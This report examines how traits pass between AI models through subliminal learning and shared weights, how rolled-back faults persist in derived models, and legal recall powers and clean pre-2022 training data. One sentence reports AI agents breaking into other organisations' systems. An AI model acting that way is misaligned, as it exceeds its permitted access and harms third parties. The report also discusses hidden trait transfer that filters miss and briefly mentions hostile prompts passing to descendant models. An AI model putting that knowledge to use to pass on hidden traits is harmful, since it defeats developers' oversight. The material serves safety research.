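One proposed explanation for the transfer is that the hidden preference is a simple way to fit the data. On this account, anything that discourages a student from memorising individual examples, such as a low rank, more data or a penalty on large changes, makes it more likely to learn the preference instead. A heavier penalty for departing from the reference model can therefore strengthen the transfer, as it did in the owl experiment with preference pairs.

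The strongest challenge to the condition of shared weights comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small base models whose makers had varied the starting weights, the order of the data or the data itself, and trained many students on number sequences under different settings. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

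| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| The text only, in a different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Model family, but not size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
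| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia when they combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, which should not produce transfer under Blank and colleagues' account.

Most of the measurements are compatible, though the broadest conclusions aren't. Full fine-tuning produces little or no transfer with 10,000 examples, but it does produce transfer with more data or in other models. LoRA is therefore not the cause, but it makes transfer much easier. This matters because developers commonly use LoRA with small datasets to build on someone else's model. The claim that an adaptive optimizer is necessary is also wrong as a general rule, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce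 the contrary result with Nief and colleagues' settings.

Under the theorem, transfer should occur between models that share weights, but the theorem doesn't rule out transfer between models that don't. A failure to transfer between GPT-4.1 and Qwen is compatible with a gain of one or two points between small base models. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Tang and colleagues designed their method to detect any transfer at all, and their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general ability. In a second experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But when the researchers removed the animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from the 160M Pythia to the 410M one, so that signal was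 probably not very hidden.

Studies still disagree about what in the teacher's number sequences carries the trait. When Tang and colleagues replaced the sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In larger chat models, both Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues lost most of the transfer when they shuffled the numbers. In some models the signal may lie in how often each number appears, and in others in the order of the numbers.

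### Family resemblance among public models

Laboratory experiments with student models show what can pass between models, but not how alike real model families are. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each one to its recorded parent. Models in the same family resembled each other more than unrelated models did. Unlike in simple asexual reproduction, however, two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child, because changes came quickly and in the same direction. The study compared entries in the models' descriptions, such as licences, languages and documentation, so it measured how developers adapt models and provides little evidence about whether a habit such as flattery survives adaptation.

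Huang and Cai compared Tülu-3 8B with a sibling model trained from the same base. The comparison suggests that a shared base passes on some of a model's pattern of sycophancy, but that later training determines most of it. A developer can't assume that every model derived from a faulty parent has the fault to the same degree, and would have to test each one.

### After the parent goes back

Restoring an earlier version of the parent does not change fine-tuned, merged or distilled models, because they have their own weights. This is only partly true when a company stores a customer's LoRA adapter separately and loads it on top of the parent. Replacing the parent then also removes the parent's trait from the customer's model, though the adapter may fit the older weights less well. Datasets that contain the faulty version's answers or judgements also remain after the rollback, and they can pass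 the trait to models trained on them later.

If the developer continues training the restored checkpoint on the withdrawn version's answers, the trait could return even after a filter has removed every visible sign of it. The withdrawn version was trained from that checkpoint, so the two share starting weights, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do. Restoring a checkpoint from much earlier in pretraining might help, since in Tang and colleagues' Pythia models earlier checkpoints generally acquired less from the same teacher, but those checkpoints also have fewer skills. Leaving the withdrawn version's answers and judgements out of the training data altogether would sacrifice less.

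## Correcting derived models after release

Rolling back a parent model leaves its descendants as they were, so someone has to correct each of them separately. Only the holder of a derived model's weights can do that:

| Where the derived model is | Who can correct it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company that made the parent | The company | The cost of repeating the training |
| On the company's servers, tuned for a customer | The company, with the customer's data and tests | The customer's tuning may fit only the faulty parent |
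| On someone else's computer, after a download | Whoever has the copy | The publisher can't reach the copy and may not know it exists |

### Models on the developer's own servers

A company that fine-tuned its own parent model usually has the weights, the training data and a record of which model came from which, so it can repeat the fine-tuning from the corrected parent. But it may decide that the fault doesn't justify retraining. OpenAI, for example, did not restart GPT-5.5's training to remove the goblins.

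Customers' models are harder to correct, even when the company hosts them. If the customer's tuning is a LoRA adapter, the company can replace the parent model and keep the adapter. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an adapter works only with the exact checkpoint it was trained on, and that its behaviour on any other version is undefined.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a single weight controls how much a model praises users, and that it is 3 in the faulty parent. The value that best fits the customer's training examples is 1, so the adapter learns to subtract 2. On the restored parent, where the weight is 0, the same adapter lowers it to −2, and the assistant belittles its users. A new adapter trained on the restored parent would instead raise the weight from 0 to 1.

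The company should retune the adapter on the corrected parent and let the customer test the result before it replaces the current version. Retuning requires the customer's training data, so either the company or the customer must have kept it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A publisher can delete a model's page from Hugging Face, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Many of these copies now differ from the original. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that much of the reuse on Hugging Face consists of converting models to 4-bit or 8-bit versions, which need less memory. A converted model is a separate file with its own page, and it probably keeps most of the original's traits.

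The clearest measurements of how long withdrawn material circulates are for datasets, which, like models, spread as files anyone can copy. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, is one of several datasets that their owners withdrew after criticism. One count found 21 GitHub projects still using it after the withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four in December 2022. The actual decline may be smaller, because searching GitHub by name returned no such projects and the researchers had to rely on a web search.

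*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study by Peng and colleagues, which found that published papers had used retracted image datasets hundreds of times, months after the retractions. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), researchers also added masks to the faces in such datasets during the pandemic to improve facial recognition, and derived datasets often lost the warnings that came with the originals.

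A public notice of a fault doesn't necessarily reach the copies either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a corpus of papers used as training data, for 38,422 scientific papers retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,229 of them. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. A model trained on this corpus would learn most of these papers as ordinary science.

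The same study randomly sampled 400 retracted papers from a larger set and found that 53% were cited a year or more after retraction. Nearly all of them were flagged as retracted in the OpenAlex database, so the information was easy to find. Some of the later citations may have been criticisms, but the researchers tried to check this and could not.

Withdrawn model weights may stay in use for more or less time than withdrawn datasets. Developers soon move to newer models, whereas a dataset is useful for years. But a fine-tuned descendant can stay in a product long after people stop downloading its parent.

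### Records of parentage

To warn people who hold derived models, a publisher has to know which models derive from its own. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Owners can name a model's parent in the base_model field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that more than 60% of the models had no documented parent. Some of these may not have a parent, so the share with an undocumented parent is probably lower.

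Missing records make derived models harder to trace with each generation. If developers recorded 40% of the links between parent and child models, and whether they recorded one link had no bearing on the next, a publisher could trace 40% of a model's children, 16% of its grandchildren and 6.4% of its great-grandchildren.

Other records are also incomplete. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that 67% of models have a model card, a document describing the model, and that these cards follow no standard. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traced derivations among models published from March 2022 to February 2026 by combining several kinds of metadata, because no single field was complete.

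A derived model's record may name its parent but omit the parent's version. According to *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), more than 93% of models on Hugging Face have no version in their names. After a rollback, a missing version makes it hard to tell which derived models need correction, since those tuned from the version before the faulty one do not.

Researchers are trying to determine from the models themselves whether one was derived from another. The modelDNA program compares samples of two models' weights and returns one of eight verdicts with a probability. If a measurement is missing, the program fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing data never counts as evidence of kinship.

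Similarity alone can't show which model came from which, because two models tuned from the same parent are also similar. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the data each model was tuned on. Suppose a developer tunes model A on medical text to make B, which then gives that text a higher probability than A does. Model C should have inherited this increase if it came from B, but not if it came directly from A. The method needs the tuning data, or something close to it. Neither this method nor a similarity comparison is likely to identify a student that learned from the parent's outputs but started from unrelated weights.

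### Whether descendants follow a fix

There is little direct evidence on whether developers update derived models after a correction to the parent. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* concludes that the methods researchers use to track updates of ordinary software libraries don't work for models, partly because the records are so incomplete.

According to the same paper, only 12% of software projects that load a model directly from Hugging Face specify which revision of the model to use. If a publisher uploads corrected weights under the old name, the other 88% will normally get the correction, without notice, the next time they download the model. The 12% will keep the faulty version until someone changes the setting.

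Correcting the released weights doesn't help models already fine-tuned from them, because those models contain their own copy of the faulty weights. It can also harm adapters, since an adapter that names its parent without a revision would load on the corrected weights, causing the mismatch described above.

Publishers can avoid some of this confusion by giving each corrected version a new number. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends this for datasets and gives the example of Iris, a table of flower measurements that researchers have used for decades. Several versions with different measurements circulated under the same name, so published results on Iris are not necessarily comparable.

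### Tuning again from the corrected parent

The most reliable remedy is for the developer to fine-tune the corrected parent on the same data as before and test the result. If other models were derived from the old version, their developers have to wait for the new one and then do the same.

To correct a merged model, its developer has to replace the faulty model and merge again, because the merged model contains a share of every model that went into it. A distilled student needs new training data from the corrected teacher. Conmy's experiments with blackmail and censorship suggest that deleting the old examples that show the trait probably won't be enough.

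*Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (2024) proposes a way to organise data removal across related models. It represents the models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to its descendants. When data must be removed, a program finds the model that learned it directly and all of that model's descendants, then updates them all. A descendant of several affected models needs several removals. A company could keep such a graph for its own models, but the records on public hubs are too incomplete to build one. The method also requires knowing which data to remove, and nobody can list the data behind many acquired traits.

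### Subtracting the parent's correction from its children

If retraining is impossible, a developer can apply the parent's correction to the child by arithmetic on the weights. Let u be the faulty update and d the change that fine-tuning made:

faulty parent = old parent + u

child = old parent + u + d

Let u be the new parent's weights minus the old parent's, and d the change made by the child's tuning. Subtracting u from the child leaves the old parent plus d. Anyone with the weights of both parent versions can calculate u, so a publisher who releases the earlier checkpoint lets others correct the children. To remove only the trait, a developer can subtract a narrower task vector instead.

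The method has the same weakness as moving an adapter. Fine-tuning learned d on the faulty parent and might have learned a different d on the old one. In the praise-weight example, subtraction gives −2, while retuning gives 1.

A merged model may contain only a share of u, in which case subtracting all of u would overcorrect. A 4-bit copy holds rounded weights, so its owner would do better to correct the full-precision version and convert it again.

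Getting a model's parent wrong is a worse error. If a developer subtracts u from a model tuned from the old parent, which never contained u, the result is old parent − u + d. The subtraction could push the model towards the opposite of the trait.

The earlier experiments with *LSSF*, K-FADE and the chess models suggest that a weight change calculated on one model can work on a closely related one.

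These experiments restored safe behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened, repeated an earlier correction or added a skill. None tested the situation after a rollback, where a correction calculated on a faulty parent model has to remove the inherited trait from models that others have already tuned from it. Until someone tests this, a developer can't assume that a vector calculated on the parent will correct its children without damaging what they learned.

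### Testing children for the parent's faults

Testing doesn't require the parent's weights or the original training data, and it can use what the publisher already knows about the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that hostile prompts designed to defeat a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models did. The paper adds that weaknesses pass only from parent to child, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and doesn't change the parent.

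A publisher who rolls back a model could release the prompts that exposed the fault. Holders of derived models could then run those prompts on their models, even if nobody had recorded where the models came from.

A derived model may pass a test for the exact behaviour that led to the rollback and still have the trait in a hidden form, or a related fault like those in Zhao and Zhong's student models. Its developer should therefore test for other behaviours too.

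### Orders to delete models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models built on data they obtained or used unlawfully. Its order against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data, covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes how this remedy developed.

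Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines "Affected Work Product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to delete this work product and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so.

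The words "in whole or in part" would probably cover a new model that Everalbum had fine-tuned from an affected one, and any archived checkpoint trained on the pictures. A checkpoint saved before the company first used the pictures should fall outside the definition, so a company that had kept one could return to it. The deletion clause binds only the company, its staff and people acting in concert with it who know of the order. It doesn't mention models that independent developers built from Everalbum's.

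A later order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops, goes further. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave the chain 45 days to delete the photos and videos, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to:

- identify every third party that had received such material from it, except government bodies;
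- send each of them the complaint and the order, with an instruction to delete the material and anything derived from it;
- demand written confirmation, and pass any replies to the FTC.

The instruction would cover a model that a recipient had derived itself. However, the order requires Rite Aid to send the instruction but doesn't specify what happens if an outside recipient refuses to comply, and it doesn't require Rite Aid to trace people who got the material from a recipient. The publisher of weights on a public hub wouldn't even have a list of the first recipients.

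A downstream company may delete its models without being ordered to. OkCupid, a dating site, gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. In its March 2026 settlement with the FTC, OkCupid promised only not to misrepresent its privacy policies. CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

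These orders are of limited use against acquired traits, because they depend on how a company collected or used personal data. The FTC would have no such basis for ordering the deletion of a model that learned to flatter from lawfully collected clicks. The remedy may also become rarer. Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026) reports that in March 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agency set aside an order against the AI company Rytr in December 2025, partly because it "unduly burdens" innovation. The government has told the FTC to review its other orders on the same ground.

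### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that depends on a model's compliance and risks, so it could apply to a model with a dangerous trait. It covers *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request providers" to do any of the following, where necessary and appropriate:

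- comply with their duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. Fines for breaking the rules on these models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

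It is unclear what recalling a model means. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, the products built around models, and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* still does. Withdrawal is a measure "aiming to prevent" a system from being made available. Recall aims to get the system back from those who use it, take it out of service or disable it. If the same meanings apply to models, a publisher of open weights can withdraw a model by deleting its download page. The publisher can't disable copies on other people's computers, but a public request to stop using the model might count as a recall, since the definition requires only that the measure aim at this.

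The power probably doesn't extend to models that others have derived. Article 93 addresses providers and refers only to "the model". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights and publishes the result under their own name becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The developer would have to use more than a million times as much computation to become a provider.

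The rules are stricter for models derived within the same company. *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model. A request to recall a model might therefore also cover the provider's own fine-tuned versions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also apply to models a company never releases.

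Regulators may find some derived models easier to reach as parts of products. A company that builds a fine-tuned model into a product has made an AI system, and the definitions of recall and withdrawal do apply to AI systems. National authorities enforce the rules for most such systems, so they would have to act on one product at a time.

The Commission has started with requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety and the monitoring of released models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission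 spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could "even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Article 89(2) of the Act also lets a company that builds a system on someone else's general-purpose model complain to the Commission if it suspects that the provider has broken its duties, which include giving information to such companies. A complaint could reveal a fault in the parent model, but the company would still have to correct its own model.

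## Human text from before 2022 as clean training data

A developer who tunes a derived model again, or resumes training from a clean checkpoint, also needs data without the trait. Otherwise, further training will bring it back. Recent web text carries this risk because language models wrote part of it. One precaution is to train on text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and model-written pages began to spread.

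### The comparison with old steel

Some writers compare human text from before 2022 with *low-background steel*. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air carried radioactive particles that ended up in the metal. Some of the radiation measured by a detector built from that metal comes from the detector itself, so laboratories looked for steel made before 1945, much of it from sunken ships. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) describes a June 2023 essay in which the blogger Matt Rickard applied the idea to training data. Lab News' *Lab Babble* also likens 2022 to 1945.

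The comparison with old steel is only partly apt. Lab News adds that modern steelmaking produces clean metal anyway, and that old steel was expensive because it was hard to retrieve, not because it was scarce. Old text is easier to obtain because anyone can copy a file, but the web, unlike modern steel, is not getting cleaner.

Researchers use different cutoff dates for clean text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models came into circulation. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) uses March 2022, and others use the release of ChatGPT. A cautious developer can take the earliest date and lose less than a year of text.

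### How much of the web comes from models

Visokay and colleagues made the broadest measurement, sampling 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, an open archive that many developers use for training data. They ran Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, on every page. They also ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, on the English pages. The model-written share includes pages that a model had only edited.

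Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same archive and classifier, but only for English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new websites, and tests the longest paragraph from the oldest copy of each page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers new articles and lists, and counts an article as AI-written only if a model wrote most of it.

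| Sample | Date of the estimate | Detector | Detector's errors | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 million pages of all ages and languages | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Open Pangram catches about 72% of English and 36% of other model-written texts; false alarms on 4.5% of English-only pages. The estimate corrects for errors | 24% |
| 10,000 English pages of all ages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | Not stated; it flagged about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT | 10% |
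| New English websites, in 33 monthly samples | First half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | None on texts of more than 50 words, in a small test | 35% |
| 55,400 English articles published since 2020 | First quarter of 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | False alarms on 1.4% to 1.8%; misses of 0.1% to 2.0% | 50% |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Samples of all pages include many that people wrote years ago, so they give lower shares than samples of new pages. When Pew Research Center looked only at pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share rose from 10% to over a third, close to the figure for new websites. Articles have the highest share, perhaps because companies publish them in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. Visokay and colleagues also found a difference by language, estimating 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages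 with no English.

That leaves a large gap between two studies of English pages from the same summer, 33% and 10%, which used the same classifier. Part of the explanation is correction for errors. With a single detector, the calculation is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

If Open Pangram flags 27% of English pages, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction in which the error rates vary with a page's length, language and type. Pew Research Center reported the flagged share without correction. Its detector setting was probably also stricter, since it raised false alarms on about 1% of older .com pages rather than 4.5%. For both studies to be right, Pew's setting would have to miss about 70% of model-written pages.

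The other two studies may understate error rates. Dolezal and colleagues tested 20 model-written and 20 human texts of each length, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Graphite, a marketing agency, tested the detectors on articles that three recent models wrote from a single prompt, but not on model drafts that a person had rewritten, which are harder to recognise.

The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented this as a sign that AI writing had levelled off. Visokay and colleagues found that the share among all pages was rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be true, because if half of all new pages come from models, the share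 among all pages keeps rising towards half as new pages replace old ones. But a constant share of new pages would not make that rise speed up, so the AI-written share of new pages other than articles may be catching up.

### Filtering new text

A developer could train on recent text and delete the pages that a detector flags, but at the error rates above, about one in eight of the remaining pages would still be model-written. Of every 1,000 English pages, about 330 are model-written. The detector catches about 238 of these and misses 92. It also deletes 30 human pages and keeps 640, which leaves 732 pages in total.

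Using two detectors helps separate model-written text from false alarms. On Wikipedia articles from before March 2022, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31, with no article in common. On 2,909 articles from August 2024, they flagged 156 and 96, with 45 in common. This suggests that false alarms are random, while both detectors tend to flag model-written text. Requiring both to agree gives more certainty that a page is model-written, but a developer who wants clean data should delete anything that either detector flags, because losing a few human pages does less harm than keeping model-written ones.

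The developer can also choose sources with less model-written text. In August 2026 such text made up about 6% of the text on .gov and .edu sites and 12% on the few hundred sites that others link to most, but 28% on the least connected ones. None of these groups is as clean as an old snapshot, and government and university pages cover only part of what people write about.

### Model collapse

The best-known danger of training on model-written text is *model collapse*, in which models get worse as each generation learns from the output of earlier ones. A bell curve can illustrate the mechanism without a neural network. We draw 100 values from the curve and calculate their average and their variance (the average squared distance from that average). We then draw 100 new values from a bell curve with this average and variance, and repeat the process.

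The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true average. With 100 values, the expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% in each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. That figure is the mean over many repetitions, and a few repetitions that drift upwards raise it. A typical repetition ends at about 13%.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the 1% bias, but the typical repetition still shrinks to about 36%. Random percentage gains and losses don't cancel out, just as a loss of 10% followed by a gain of 10% leaves 1% less than before.

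The loss is greatest among rare values. In the original curve, about one value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% and the centre stays put, only about one in 1,000 lies that far out. The equivalent in a language model would be the loss of unusual words, opinions and facts. But the centre also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 generations, in no particular direction.

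### Whether to replace or add

In this calculation, each generation discards the earlier data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) calls this procedure Replace and cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for the finding that it can lead to unlimited degradation. Under the alternative, Accumulate, each generation keeps all earlier data and adds the new output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that Accumulate is closer to what developers do and can avoid collapse.

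The table below shows how much difference this makes for the bell curve. In the Accumulate column, generation 10 fits its curve to the 100 original values plus 100 from each of the nine earlier curves. In the last column, the sample stays at 100 values, but ten of them are new values from the original curve, representing new human text.

| Generation | Replace | Accumulate | Ten new human values each time |
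|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% | 95.0% |

Under Accumulate, only 1% of the data is original by the hundredth generation, but the variance has almost stopped falling. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its errors have less effect. The expected variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(100 × k²) in generation k, for a total loss of about 1.6%.

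Critics of Accumulate reply that it needs favourable conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir (2025) for this point and adds that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the amount of training data grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes two stronger objections, that collapse persists even in mixed data and that accumulation only delays it.

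Differences in the type of error may explain much of the disagreement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: the sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. The bell-curve calculation includes only the first, which is random. The other two can push every generation in the same direction.

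Suppose every fitted curve had 10% less variance than its data, as might happen with a language model that always favoured common phrasing. Under Replace, almost no variance would be left after 100 generations. Under Accumulate, the pooled data would still have about 65% of the original variance, but that share would keep falling, ever more slowly. With ten new human values in each sample, the variance would settle at about 51%. In this example, accumulation only delays the collapse, while a steady supply of new human data stops it.

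Real training resembles the last two columns more than the first, because old Common Crawl snapshots remain available and people still write about half of new articles. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested similar conditions, with a training set that grew every generation. Each round added human text the model had not seen, but the human share fell over time. The paper measured how many generations passed before performance dropped below a chosen threshold. This is more useful to a developer than knowing whether collapse happens in the limit, because developers train a finite number of generations.

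A severe collapse therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old text and can still find new human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, however, warns that even a small proportion of model-written data can start a collapse. It is also unclear how the theory applies to the web, where many unrelated models write text. Dolezal and colleagues note that a model may be harmed mainly by output from its own family, which would make training on web text safer than the calculations suggest.

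### Particular habits

Losing variety is a different problem from inheriting a particular habit. The bell curve loses its rare values and its centre drifts at random, but neither effect would make every model overuse the same phrase. Keeping old human text in the training data counters the loss of variety but only dilutes an inherited habit.

Suppose people use some phrase once per page, and post-training doubles whatever rate a model learned in pretraining. A model trained only on human text uses the phrase twice per page. If s is the model-written share of the next model's pretraining text, its rate will be

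new rate = 2 × [(1 − s) × 1 + s × old rate].

With s at 24%, the rate rises to 2.5, then 2.7, and levels off at 2.9. With s at 50%, it rises by one in every generation (3, 4, 5) and never levels off. The example assumes that developers do nothing about the phrase and that every model-written page comes from the previous model. Without the doubling, each new mixture would bring the rate closer to the human one.

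The web does contain more of the models' habits than it used to. Pew Research Center counted them in English pages from January 2023 and January 2026:

| Per 10,000 words | January 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before the "and" of a list) | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words that models favour, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar | 0.9 | 2.4 |

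Only about a tenth of the pages were flagged as model-written, so if the others had not changed, the flagged pages would have to contain about ten times as many em dashes as an ordinary page. More likely, the detector missed many model-written pages, or people have begun to write like the models. Filtering out model-written pages would not remove habits that people have picked up from models.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that model-written websites were more positive in tone, with an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other websites. The model-written pages were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning. They found no significant loss of accuracy or stylistic variety, although the public widely expects both. Training on more positive text might make a model more agreeable, but they did not train any models.

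There is little evidence that models pick up chatbot habits from web text, and in the clearest test, one such habit came from fine-tuning instead. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to complete sentences beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have". The hypothesis was that base models trained on recent text would have learned the phrase from the web, where chatbots' answers had spread it. The test compared 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, whose training text predates ChatGPT, with 24 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, whose training text includes the phrase. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo's probability was still near zero. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then multiplied it by about 200.

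The OLMo base model had learned how chatbots talk and could imitate one when a story called for it, but it did not write that way by default. This result covers only one highly recognisable phrase and one small model, so a subtler habit, such as an upbeat tone, might still pass into a model's ordinary writing. The result is consistent with the history of the goblin habit, which also spread through fine-tuning data.

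Text from before 2022 is of limited use because fine-tuning data consists mostly of example conversations with an assistant, and hardly any existed before ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues expect the state of the web to matter little after pretraining, because developers generate most of the later data themselves. A developer who pretrains a model on text from 2021 can still make it flattering by fine-tuning it on a flattering model's answers. Filters can't be relied on to prevent this, since subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it.

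### How clean old text is

Text from before 2022 contains some output from early language models. Visokay and colleagues treat the amount as negligible because few people used GPT-2 or GPT-3 to write web pages. To check this, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages saved before 2022, and it flagged only 2. But Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version, Pangram v3, failed to recognise text from the two oldest OpenAI models they tested. If Pangram 4 also misses such text, the check shows that old pages contain almost no chatbot text but is weaker evidence that they contain little text from GPT-3.

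Programs also generated web pages long before language models. Spam programs assembled text from templates, and Google Translate has produced translations since 2006. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the bilingual pages saved before 2022. Visokay and colleagues count these as false alarms, and the clustering of flagged pages on particular sites suggests that templates triggered the detector. A templated page may contain no chatbot text and still have little human writing, so detectors of language-model text can't determine how much of the old web people wrote.

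The date shown on a web page can be older than its text. A site's owner can rewrite a page in 2025 and leave "2019" at the top, and a developer who downloads it today gets the new text with the old date. The date an archive saved a copy is more reliable, because text in a 2021 snapshot must have existed in 2021. Developers should therefore take the text from the snapshot rather than the live site.

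Models are also worse at predicting text written after their training data ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured this in bits per byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.86 bits per byte for text from before its 2023 cutoff and 1.21 for text from after it, an increase of 42%. For TypewriterLM, trained on English from before 1913, the increase was 30%. Some of the increase may reflect differences between the two sets of text, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites research which found that larger models have the same weakness, and that further pretraining on recent text recovers only part of the loss. An assistant whose training data stopped in 2022 would also know nothing of later laws, medicines or software.

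Text from before 2022 also contains human faults. The retracted papers in peS2o and the web text behind GPT-2's toxic output both date from before ChatGPT. Old text, like an old checkpoint, is never free of every fault. It can protect against habits that began with chatbots, but not against prejudice, error or flattery between people.

### Models trained only on old text

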